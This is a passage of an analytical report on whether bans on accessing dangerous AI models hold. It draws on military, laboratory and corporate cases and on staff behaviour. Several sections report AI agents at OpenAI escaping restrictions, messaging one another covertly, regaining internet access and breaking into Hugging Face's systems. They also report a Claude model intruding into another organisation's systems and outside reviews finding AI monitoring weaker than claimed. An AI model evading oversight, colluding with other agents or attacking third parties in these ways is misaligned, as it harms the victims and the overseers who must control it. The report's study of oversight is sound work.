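The 2023 statement could be accurate, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 after Indian users had tried it. But the board was supposed to review models before release, so a later review would mean it had failed at its task, whatever it decided. The board belonged to both companies, so Microsoft could not waive its approval alone, and if the reports are right, this was a violation by an institution.

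It is less clear that pressure caused Microsoft to run the test. Competition is the obvious explanation, since Microsoft wanted to take search business from Google, but the test was already running in November 2022, and the public race between AI companies began only when ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month. A manager might also have decided that a small test did not count as a release.

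The test required the safety board's approval, but Microsoft already had the model and the users, so it could proceed without it. OpenAI's objection did not stop the test. A partner with a veto would need a practical way to enforce it, such as withholding the model until the review was complete.

### The US military and Claude

Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model the US military had authorised for classified work. Anthropic's terms banned its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused.

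On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) report in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* that most agencies had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon got six months to phase it out. About an hour after the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would have Anthropic designated a supply chain risk. The company was to keep serving the military for "no more than six months", until 27 August at the latest.

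The war with Iran began the next day, and the military kept using Claude. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, writes that AI was helping the military rapidly identify potential targets. The phase-out had permitted this use from the start, so TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* is misleading in presenting it as a breach of the ban.

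On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave every unit 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The affected systems included those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News, and only Davies could grant an exemption. She would consider exemptions only for critical national security work with "no viable alternative", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Units requesting an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

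Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a second memo from Davies, dated 2 April, that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline from 2 September to 29 September. It was almost identical to the first memo but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". A federal judge had suspended the ban a week earlier, which probably explains both changes.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent and other reporters that the military had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models by 10 September, and that he expected to finish by the end of the month. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reported on 20 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, more than a month after Hegseth's deadline, and that nobody had explained the delay.

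### Two courts and two answers

For much of 2026, it was unclear what the ban required, because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws and a different court dealt with each designation.

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the first designation on 26 March. She ruled against them on 27 August, the day Hegseth's six months ran out. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Lin's orders still allowed the Pentagon to replace Claude by lawful means.

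A federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge to the second designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints the court's April order refusing to suspend it. The judges did not want to force the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during a war. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The court rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted.

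Lin's suspension of Hegseth's order affects how the missed deadline should be judged. While the order stood, Davies probably could not have extended a limit set by her superior. Once Lin suspended it, staff had to meet the April memo's deadline of 29 September.

| Use of Anthropic's models | What allowed or forbade it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| In the Iran war, from 28 February | The six-month phase-out | Permitted |
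| Mythos Preview at the National Security Agency, April | A phase-out meant for products already in use, one suspended ban and one designation still in force | Unclear |
| On military systems, 28 August to 29 September | Past Hegseth's deadline but within the one in Davies's second memo | Late, but probably permitted |
| On military systems after 29 September | Only an exemption from Davies | An overrun, unless she granted one |

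If the Pentagon last used Claude on or before 29 September, it missed its first deadline but met the extended one. If it last used Claude just before Qué!'s report, it missed the extended deadline by up to three weeks. The clearest candidate for a violation is therefore the last few weeks of use, when most of the work had already moved off Claude.

### The NSA and Mythos Preview

In April, Axios reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview, according to two unnamed sources. One source said others in the department were using the model too. It was unclear what the NSA was using it for.

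The NSA's use of Mythos Preview is harder to excuse than the use of Claude in Iran. A phase-out gives people time to remove a product they already depend on, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, almost six weeks after the ban. The NSA was adopting it while its parent department argued in court that Anthropic's technology threatened national security.

Even so, the NSA may not have violated the ban. Lin had suspended Trump's order by then, and Davies could have granted an exemption for work with no viable alternative. The answer depends on whether someone with authority approved the use beforehand, and the two anonymous sources who describe the use do not establish whether anyone did.

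Civilian agencies also showed renewed interest in Anthropic. NASA cut off at least some access to the company's services in early March, but by mid-April it was deploying Mythos Preview, according to news reports that Lin cites. The White House budget office was meanwhile setting up procedures for other agencies to use the model. The suspension of the ban made this legal, and the model's ability to find security flaws probably explains the interest.

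### A ban that did not come from danger

The government's ban on Claude was not based on a finding that the model was hazardous. Three days before the ban, Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to make Anthropic provide it without restrictions. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that they were "very close". In court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hidden from its users.

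The appeals court's majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. That danger is a reason not to depend on Claude, but it would not make an analyst afraid to open it.

Military staff therefore had less reason to avoid Claude than laboratory staff would have to avoid a model that had deceived its testers. That probably made delay easier, so the case may understate how well people would obey a ban based on real danger. The difference may not be large, since NASA's engineers knew that hot gas was burning their seals and still came to accept it, which Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance. The ban on Claude also had the support of the president and the defence secretary, who had publicly staked their authority on it, an advantage few laboratory bans would have.

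### Failing, or working late

Outside the military, people obeyed the February order remarkably fast. The court record describes agency after agency acting within hours or days:

- The Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, blocked Claude on the day of the order.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it the next day, on the ground that its use was "strictly prohibited".
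- The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week.
- The Department of Homeland Security told its technical staff to block Anthropic's tools for all users.

Some military contractors reacted just as quickly. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* quotes an investor saying that ten of his firm's companies had backed away from using Claude for defence work and were replacing it.

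Whether an institution obeys a ban or delays may depend on whether it has a substitute. The civilian agencies could switch to another chatbot, while the Pentagon had nothing else on its classified networks. Michael, who had warned Hegseth about this in January, told a podcast that it was a "whoa moment" for the department's leaders.

The timing of the military's withdrawal supports this explanation. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected it to take more than a month even to begin moving off the products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks, as Martin (2026) reports in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. By September, Maven, the targeting system built by the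 software company Palantir, had been running without Claude for months. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping models takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on them takes far longer.

But the order also gave the two groups different deadlines. It told the civilian agencies to stop at once, and they did. It gave the Pentagon six months, and the Pentagon took about seven. Both groups may simply have worked to their deadlines. If Trump had ordered the military to stop the same day, it might have shut Claude off and accepted the disruption, or it might have disobeyed. We don't know which, because the order gave the military more time from the start. Officials presumably guessed that an immediate ban would fail.

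The phase-out also allowed more use of the model than the overrun did. From 27 February to Hegseth's deadline was 181 days, and the extension to 29 September added 33. If use had stayed constant, about 85% of it would have fallen within the permitted six months. The true share is probably higher, since the military had moved most of its work by early September. If a model were actually dangerous, a six-month phase-out in which everyone followed the rules could do far more harm than missing the deadline by a month.

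The military's ban seems to have worked late rather than failed. That is less reassuring for AI laboratories than it sounds, because the Pentagon gave up a supplier but kept the capability. It replaced Claude with models from OpenAI, xAI and others, and Michael said that Maven's users liked some of them better. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had a strong motive to say so, but if he is right, the military lost little in the end.

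A laboratory that bans its own most capable model has no equal replacement to offer. If it waits until it has one, the replacement may be about as dangerous. The case with the most similar pressure is the NSA's reported use of Mythos Preview. It is a closer match than the withdrawal of Claude because few other models, if any, could find flaws as well at the time. The NSA seems to have found a way to use the model, though this is a single case with weak sourcing and an unclear legal status.

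Microsoft's test in India fits neither description. Microsoft only had to wait for a review by a board it had helped create, and did not have to give anything up or find a substitute.

### Records that could settle it

Pentagon units use an official website to report their progress in removing Anthropic's products. If those reports show when each unit received a working replacement and when it last used Claude, they could help distinguish between the explanations for the delay. If most units stopped within a week or two of getting the replacement, whenever it arrived, the lack of a substitute would explain the delay. If most stopped in the last days of September, including units that had had a replacement since June, the deadline would explain it. If some units kept using Claude after both the replacement and the deadline, without an exemption, the ban would have failed in those units.

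Knowing how many exemptions Davies grants, and how often they are renewed, would also help. A few exemptions with end dates would fit her promise to grant them only in rare cases, while dozens of renewals would look more like NASA's waivers. For the NSA, the important document is any approval it had for Mythos Preview, especially its date.

To tell whether Microsoft broke its own rule, it would be enough to know when its safety board first received GPT-4 for review and when the first user in India got an answer from the model. Instead of relying on surveys of office workers, employers could check their own network logs, as the hospital did for patient records. They would need to count only the tools they had expressly forbidden, and to include use by managers.

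## Whether teams restrain or encourage contact with a hazard

Most people who work near a dangerous system have colleagues, who may stop them from breaking a rule or show them that everybody breaks it. Aircraft carrier crews and NASA's booster engineers both worked in close teams, with opposite results. Experiments on obedience and on reporting suggest some reasons for the difference. Other evidence comes from historical cases of scientists handling something they knew could kill, and from a detailed account, available since the summer of 2026, of how one AI company's staff reacted to misbehaving models.

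### Two colleagues who refuse

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale University that they were helping with research on memory. An experimenter ordered each volunteer to give another man a stronger electric shock for each wrong answer, from 15 volts up to 450. The other man was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram then varied who else was in the room.

| Version | Volunteers who went to 450 volts |
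|---|---|
| No fellow volunteers | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Two fellow volunteers obey | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| Two fellow volunteers refuse | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| A fellow volunteer presses the switch | 37 of 40 (93%) |

The fellow volunteers were actors too. In the version with refusals, one of them stopped after 150 volts and the other after 210, and the experimenter told the real volunteer to carry on alone. Most of the real volunteers who then stopped denied that the others' refusal was the decisive reason. If they were wrong, a company will learn little by asking engineers whether their colleagues influence them.

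The result in the last row may matter more in an office than in a psychology laboratory. The volunteers in that row had only a minor task, such as reading out the questions, and nearly all of them kept doing it. Similarly, few of the people involved in breaking a ban on an AI model would open it themselves, while others would reserve the computers or write the test questions.

The refusers in Milgram's experiment were disobeying an order, so his result suggests that seeing colleagues disobey makes disobedience easier, whether or not that makes the team safer. Two engineers who refuse a manager's order to use a forbidden model should make it easier for a third to refuse, but two who open the model despite a company ban should also make it easier for a third to join them.

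The psychologist Gina Perry listened to recordings of Milgram's experiments and found that the experimenter often went beyond his script to press people who wanted to stop. In Milgram's own follow-up questionnaire, only 56% of volunteers said they had fully believed the shocks were real, and when Perry and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2020, they found that those who believed were more likely to stop. So the 65% probably overstates how many people would knowingly do serious harm on orders. It is less clear that these flaws would explain a gap as large as 26 versus 4, since both versions had the experimenter and the fake shocks.

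Jerry Burger's 2009 partial replication of Milgram's experiment casts more doubt on the effect of peers. Burger ended each session at 150 volts for ethical reasons. Without a peer, 70% of volunteers were ready to go further, compared with 63% of those who had watched one peer refuse at 90 volts. That difference could be due to chance. Milgram had used two peers who refused, while Burger used one, who quit before the man receiving the shocks had demanded to be let out, so a lone objector who speaks before the danger is obvious may have little effect.

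The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, applies similar reasoning to whole companies. He argues that if one person or laboratory stops developing more capable AI, others will find it easier to stop too. But Milgram's volunteers gained nothing by carrying on, whereas a company that carries on could gain the customers of a competitor that stops.

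### Seeing a breach and reporting it

Colleagues can also enforce a ban by reporting people who break it. The management researcher Amy Edmondson studies what makes people willing to speak up at work. She uses the term psychological safety for a team's shared belief that members can ask questions, raise concerns or admit mistakes without being humiliated or punished.

In a 1996 study, Edmondson compared eight nursing units in two hospitals. The best-run teams had the highest recorded rates of medication errors, though she had expected them to have the lowest. The highest rate was about ten times the lowest. A second researcher, who did not know the error figures, visited the units and ranked them by how openly nurses talked about mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates. Edmondson concluded that nurses in the open units were reporting errors that nurses elsewhere hid. With eight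 units, she could not rule out that the open ones actually made more mistakes, but it is hard to see why good management would cause that.

If a company has recorded no breaches of its access ban, its staff may be following the ban, or they may be afraid to report breaches. Making reporting safer should raise the count at first, and an executive who judges compliance by the count will wrongly conclude that it has worsened.

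Reporting a colleague is also harder than admitting a mistake. A nurse who reports her own error risks her reputation, while an engineer who reports a friend for opening a forbidden model could get him fired. Psychological safety might help the engineer tell him to stop, but I would not assume it makes her more likely to tell the security team, because people in a close team may also be more loyal to one another.

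A larger team isn't necessarily more likely to report a hazard. In a 1968 study by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students talking over an intercom from separate rooms heard one speaker apparently have a seizure. Among students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The figure was 62% among those who thought one other person was listening, and 31% among those who thought four others were.

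If people decide independently, those rates give an 86% chance of at least one report from two listeners and an 84% chance from five. This is almost the same as for one person alone, because each listener feels less responsible when others are present. Companies can partly avoid this by making a particular person responsible for acting on a warning.

### Two deaths at Los Alamos

The physicists Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin died after separate accidents with the same plutonium core at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. Both had permission to work with the core, so neither broke a ban on access, but they skipped handling precautions.

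On the evening of 21 August 1945, Daghlian went back to the laboratory to continue an experiment alone, although safety rules forbade it. The only other person in the room was a guard with no part in the experiment. Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around the core to reflect neutrons into it, which brought it closer to a runaway chain reaction. His instruments showed that one more brick would start one. As he moved the brick away, he dropped it onto the pile. He died 25 days later.

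Los Alamos tightened its rules, calling for at least two people at such experiments, and began planning remotely controlled equipment. But its physicists kept working by hand. On 21 May 1946, Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment to Alvin Graves, his intended successor, with six other people in the room. Slotin had to lower a metal shell over the core without letting it close. He had removed the spacers meant to hold it open and was using a screwdriver instead. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later.

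Slotin had done the experiment this way about a dozen times. Enrico Fermi had reportedly warned him that he would be dead within a year if he carried on. But Fermi only gave advice, and Slotin was the laboratory's expert on this work, so the people watching had good reason to defer to him. The two-person rule relied on a second person to act as a check, but none of the seven people watching stopped him.

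After Slotin's death, Los Alamos stopped doing these experiments by hand. Its physicists instead used machines they controlled from about a quarter of a mile away, so a slip or a show of skill could no longer kill the experimenter. The change came only after two deaths in nine months, although the laboratory had begun planning it after the first.

### The pause in genetic engineering

Biologists showed more restraint in the 1970s. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Robert Pollack, a scientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan and telephoned her supervisor, Paul Berg, to object. Berg asked other colleagues for their views and then postponed the experiment.

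In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. One kind would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with precautions based on each experiment's risk.

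Berg later recalled that scientists had universally respected the moratorium, and no violation is publicly known. He was not a neutral judge, however, and nobody inspected laboratories. But few laboratories could do the work, and academic biologists would have gained little from a secret violation because they need to publish their results.

In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules that followed the moratorium. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) required laboratories it funded to use only certified vectors, the carriers that take foreign DNA into a bacterium. The team, which was competing with a group at Harvard to clone the rat gene for insulin, used a vector that an NIH committee had approved but the NIH's director had not yet certified. The researchers later blamed a misunderstanding. When they realised the vector was not certified, they destroyed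 the material and repeated the work with a certified vector. But they did not formally report the breach at the time, and the public learned of it months later from the journal *Science*.

The San Francisco team should have known the rule, so this counts as a violation even if the misunderstanding was genuine. The team's members corrected the breach among themselves but kept it from outsiders. I suspect many teams would handle a colleague's use of a forbidden AI model the same way. Handling it internally limits the immediate danger, but the people who wrote the rule never learn that the rule is confusing.

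The moratorium had advantages over the NIH rule. It covered only two kinds of experiment, lasted seven months and came from the field's own leaders, so a young researcher who obeyed it was following the people whose respect he wanted. By 1977, scientists expected insulin genes to be worth a lot of money, and the difference between an "approved" and a "certified" vector looked like paperwork. The vector was also safe enough that the NIH certified it that summer. Slotin, by contrast, knew how dangerous the core was, but his record of success and his standing with colleagues let a bad habit continue.

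An AI company's ban on its newest model would resemble the insulin race more than the moratorium. But the company could follow the moratorium in one respect, by having the researchers who most want to use the model help decide when to stop using it.

### What OpenAI's staff noticed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restrictions, worked together without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. Staff had noticed parts of the problem three times before the break-in.

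| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and agents using the internet when they were not allowed to | The significance of this did not reach the leaders who handled the incident in July |
| 27 June | A security alert led on-call staff to agents in a cybersecurity test | They advised that the test did not have to stop |
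| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that somebody had taken control of an internal service | They took it offline, blocked the known weaknesses and allowed tests to resume on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led responders to evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The agents regained internet access on 8 July, one day after the tests resumed. Forlini (2026) stresses in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer worried about its own data.

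The on-call staff on 27 June had worked out that agents were sending one another messages. Eight days later, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that this channel existed or why it mattered. Two separate groups had seen the behaviour, but the people deciding whether to restart the tests seem to have heard from neither.

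Part of the explanation may be that each group saw the problem in terms of its own specialty. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. Security staff had found a vulnerability and closed it, which is a sensible response to an ordinary intruder. A misalignment researcher might have asked why the models had looked for a vulnerability and whether they would look for another.

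Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, describes these episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. OpenAI largely agrees, though its technical report says only that some early signals "could have" prompted an earlier response, while its summary from the same day says "should have". Both judgments are easier to make in hindsight, since a company that tests thousands of agents must see a lot of odd behaviour. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless.

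There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI objected to continuing and was overruled. This differs from the eve of the Challenger launch, when engineers argued against flying. It looks more like Darley and Latané's experiment, in which several people knew something was wrong and each could assume somebody else would deal with it. OpenAI's remedy fits that reading, since it promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it.

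*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, adds little about the staff. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied more than a thousand records of what agents had done and thought, almost all dating from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded OpenAI's response and its plans for preventing another incident, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. METR states that, apart from the omissions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. But METR acknowledges that it made some editorial decisions so as not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

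### Whether OpenAI's restrictions held

OpenAI restricted access to its own models at least four times in 2026. These restrictions resemble access bans more closely than its decisions about public releases do.

The earliest restriction was OpenAI's pause on access to the model built for long-running tasks, after failures during internal use. OpenAI does not say when the pause began or how long it lasted. Before lifting it, staff replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. On 20 July it wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since access resumed. Nothing suggests that staff used the model during the pause, but OpenAI has not published access records that would rule it out.

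The strictest order followed the Hugging Face incident. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that only a few staff used. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving its family of models and had locked the weights. Six days later, OpenAI found that another saved version of a model from the same family was still in use at a low level, and shut that down too.

The overlooked version shows that the lockdown was incomplete, but not that anyone defied it, since whoever was using that version may not have known that the order covered it. As with the smallpox vials in Bethesda, the institution did not have a complete list of what it had forbidden. Overlooking the version for six days is much better than overlooking the vials for six decades, but these models had needed less than a week to get from regaining internet access to breaking into another company.

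In late July OpenAI also began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. In an interview that thezvi quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the slowdown to "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models. At the end of August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run and doing smaller-scale training and tests instead. It appears to have kept to the pause, though it said this significantly hurt its research. But OpenAI had set the terms itself, so the case is weak evidence about whether such an order would hold under stronger competition.

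On 20 September, an agent in training got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

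Under rules OpenAI had announced in August, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If this alert was in that category, staff overran the limit by about two hours. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked. That would be an error rather than a violation, but it would also mean that a new safeguard had made someone less careful.

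OpenAI responded with a wider pause. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, quotes a company researcher, Micah Carroll, saying that "all inference" for its most capable models had stopped, meaning that nobody could run them. TechSpot describes a somewhat narrower order that covered training, evaluations and running the models with tools. Under that order, an employee might still have been able to ask one of these models a quick question. Work was to resume once OpenAI had confirmed that the fault was fixed and had done further tests against simulated attacks.

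| Restriction | Ended by | Known contact while in force |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the long-running model | Tests of new safeguards | None reported |
| Lockdown of the prototype's family | Case-by-case approval | One overlooked version, found after six days |
| Training pause from late July | OpenAI, after two weeks | None reported |
| Wider pause from September | Confirmation of the fix and further tests | None reported |

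As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI's staff obeyed these orders. The September escape happened after the July pause had ended, and a model caused it, so it isn't evidence that staff disobeyed. But almost all the evidence comes from OpenAI.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Staff can object to a dangerous project only if they think they will keep their jobs. OpenAI seemed to reward objections in September, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns its researchers had raised during internal testing (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model had been due out in October, so cancelling the release must have been expensive.

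Less than two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

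The researchers give a different account. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR about the Hugging Face incident, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter warns that the dismissals have weakened a culture in which staff could disagree openly.

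OpenAI has not published the details needed to tell who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. A company needs rules about confidential information, especially when it is protecting model weights from theft, and a researcher can break such a rule with good intentions. The company could also enforce the rule more strictly against people whose opinions it dislikes.

An engineer who sees a colleague running a locked model will probably not tell an outside investigator if she believes that OpenAI fired Korbak for talking to METR, even if she is mistaken. For access bans, this effect on the remaining staff may matter more than the true reason. OpenAI could reduce the risk by stating exactly what staff may tell outside investigators. So far, the only evidence that colleagues have become more cautious is the researchers' word, and nobody has published a survey or a count of concerns from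 before and after October.

### Counting near misses and objections

Published records of near misses and staff objections would provide better evidence. For each warning, a company could record when someone first noticed the problem, whom they told, who decided what to do and whether the work continued. The records would have to include objections that managers accepted as well as those they overruled, and alerts that came to nothing. OpenAI's technical report provides some of this information, but for only one incident.

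According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to include staff interviews and complete records of what the models did. Interviews could show whether the team that noticed the problem in May told anyone, and whether anybody argued against restarting the tests on 7 July.

Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes. People who report promptly can usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was inadvertent. A similar scheme for AI would encourage engineers to admit having opened a forbidden model by accident. It would do less to uncover deliberate breaches, which a company would have to detect through colleagues or access logs.

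The logs could also show whether people report colleagues who break the ban. Suppose they record 40 occasions in a year when someone deliberately used a forbidden model and teammates knew about it. If the teammates reported 30 of them, the team is helping to enforce the ban, but if they reported four and more of them used the model themselves each month, the team is helping to break it.

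## Which safeguards make a prohibition hold

A company that bans its staff from accessing an AI model can support the ban in ways that range from explaining it in a paragraph to deleting the model. The weaker safeguards rely on people not wanting to break the ban, while the stronger ones make access difficult even for people who want to break it.

### Explaining the reason

Explaining a ban takes very little effort and helps most with people who misunderstand it or think it foolish. It does little to counter deadline pressure, because an engineer can agree that a model is dangerous and still need it to finish work on time.

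There is little evidence that explaining a ban helps it hold. Freedman's study of the toy robot suggests that obedience lasts longer when people feel it was their own choice, but he gave the boys hardly any reason for the ban, so he did not really test explanations. The unauthorised users of Mythos Preview, who may have thought their own use was harmless, are a better guide to what a company should say. To stop people like them, a company would have to explain why it forbids even harmless uses. It could say, for example, that every extra account gives a thief another way in.

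### Limiting who can open the model

An access list lets only named people open the model. This stops casual curiosity and most honest mistakes. Somebody has to update the list as people change jobs, and an engineer left off by mistake loses working time.

Even under a total ban, a few administrators can usually still reach the model. In the earlier example of 500 employees banned for three years, the chance of at least one violation was about 78%. If only 20 of those employees are able to open the model, the chance falls to about 6%.

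An access list is weaker against managers, who can add names to it. It also depends on every supplier and contractor with access to keep others out, as Anthropic found when outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a vendor.

### Checking the logs quickly

Logs deter people only if somebody reads them soon enough to respond. In the hospital trial, staff who got a warning email on the night of their first violation hardly ever repeated it. Without such follow-up, a log mainly helps people find out afterwards what went wrong.

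Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a Claude model got into another organisation's systems during a test in January 2026. Anthropic had the records, but its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed them. Staff found the incident only in August, while gathering files to share with METR. If Anthropic had deleted these records after 30 days, as it usually does with records of customers' use of its Mythos models, it would probably never have found the incident.

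Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious. No team could read 9.2 million transcripts, so a company that wants to check everything has to trust an AI model with much of the work.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, thinks audits should not depend on the model being audited. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports that Nadella proposes treating AI models as insider risks, with controls much like those for employees who have access to important systems. A company would limit each model's privileges, keep "tamper-proof human readable evidence" of what it did, and ensure that an authorised person could always stop it mid-task.

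Tamper-proof records would also help enforce a ban on people's access, since an administrator who opened a forbidden model could otherwise erase the evidence. But Nadella would let each company decide what its models can access and do, so his plan offers little protection when a company wants to break its own ban.

### Outside checks on monitoring

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR, agreed with Anthropic that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from its public report, they thought its monitoring was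 weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Outsiders cannot see those examples, so they cannot tell how serious the weakness is. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing. They also assessed how well Anthropic monitors its models, not its staff, but a company that misses a model's misbehaviour in its logs could also miss an engineer's.

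In a pilot exercise, METR stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities there too, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

For a second review of Anthropic in November, METR had far more non-public data and the right to disclose whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic had removed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This kind of disagreement matters for bans that take effect at a threshold, because a company that judges whether it has crossed the threshold can postpone the ban by deciding that it hasn't.

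Amodei wants the law to put outside evaluators inside AI companies, with roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic has begun working with some. An evaluator who can check access records on any day is more likely to notice a violation than one who reads a report every few months. But evaluators who spend months beside the staff may come to see things as the staff do, which was Perrow's complaint about the Berkeley researchers.

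### Requiring a second person

A company could require two people to approve any access to a forbidden model, like the two-person rule used for nuclear weapons. The rule is meant to stop someone from acting alone, whether out of curiosity or desperation. It takes up approvers' time and can delay urgent work at night. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that access to its model weights would need authorisation from two people.

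If the second person also has a 0.1% chance of breaking the ban and decides independently, the chance that both break it is one in a million. Over the 1,500 person-years of the earlier example, the chance of any violation is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,500 ≈ 0.15%

Now suppose that in a tenth of the cases in which the first person is ready to break the ban, the same pressure has also swayed the second. In the other nine tenths, the second person still decides independently. The yearly chance for each pair becomes

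0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0001

This raises the chance of at least one violation over the three years to about 14%. The second person still helps a great deal, but the risk is more than 90 times higher than it was under the assumption of independence.

| Who must break the ban | How often one pressure sways them all | Chance of any violation in three years |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Does not apply | 78% |
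| Two people | Never | 0.15% |
| Two people | One case in 100 | 1.6% |
| Two people | One case in 10 | 14.0% |
| Three people | One case in 10 | 13.9% |

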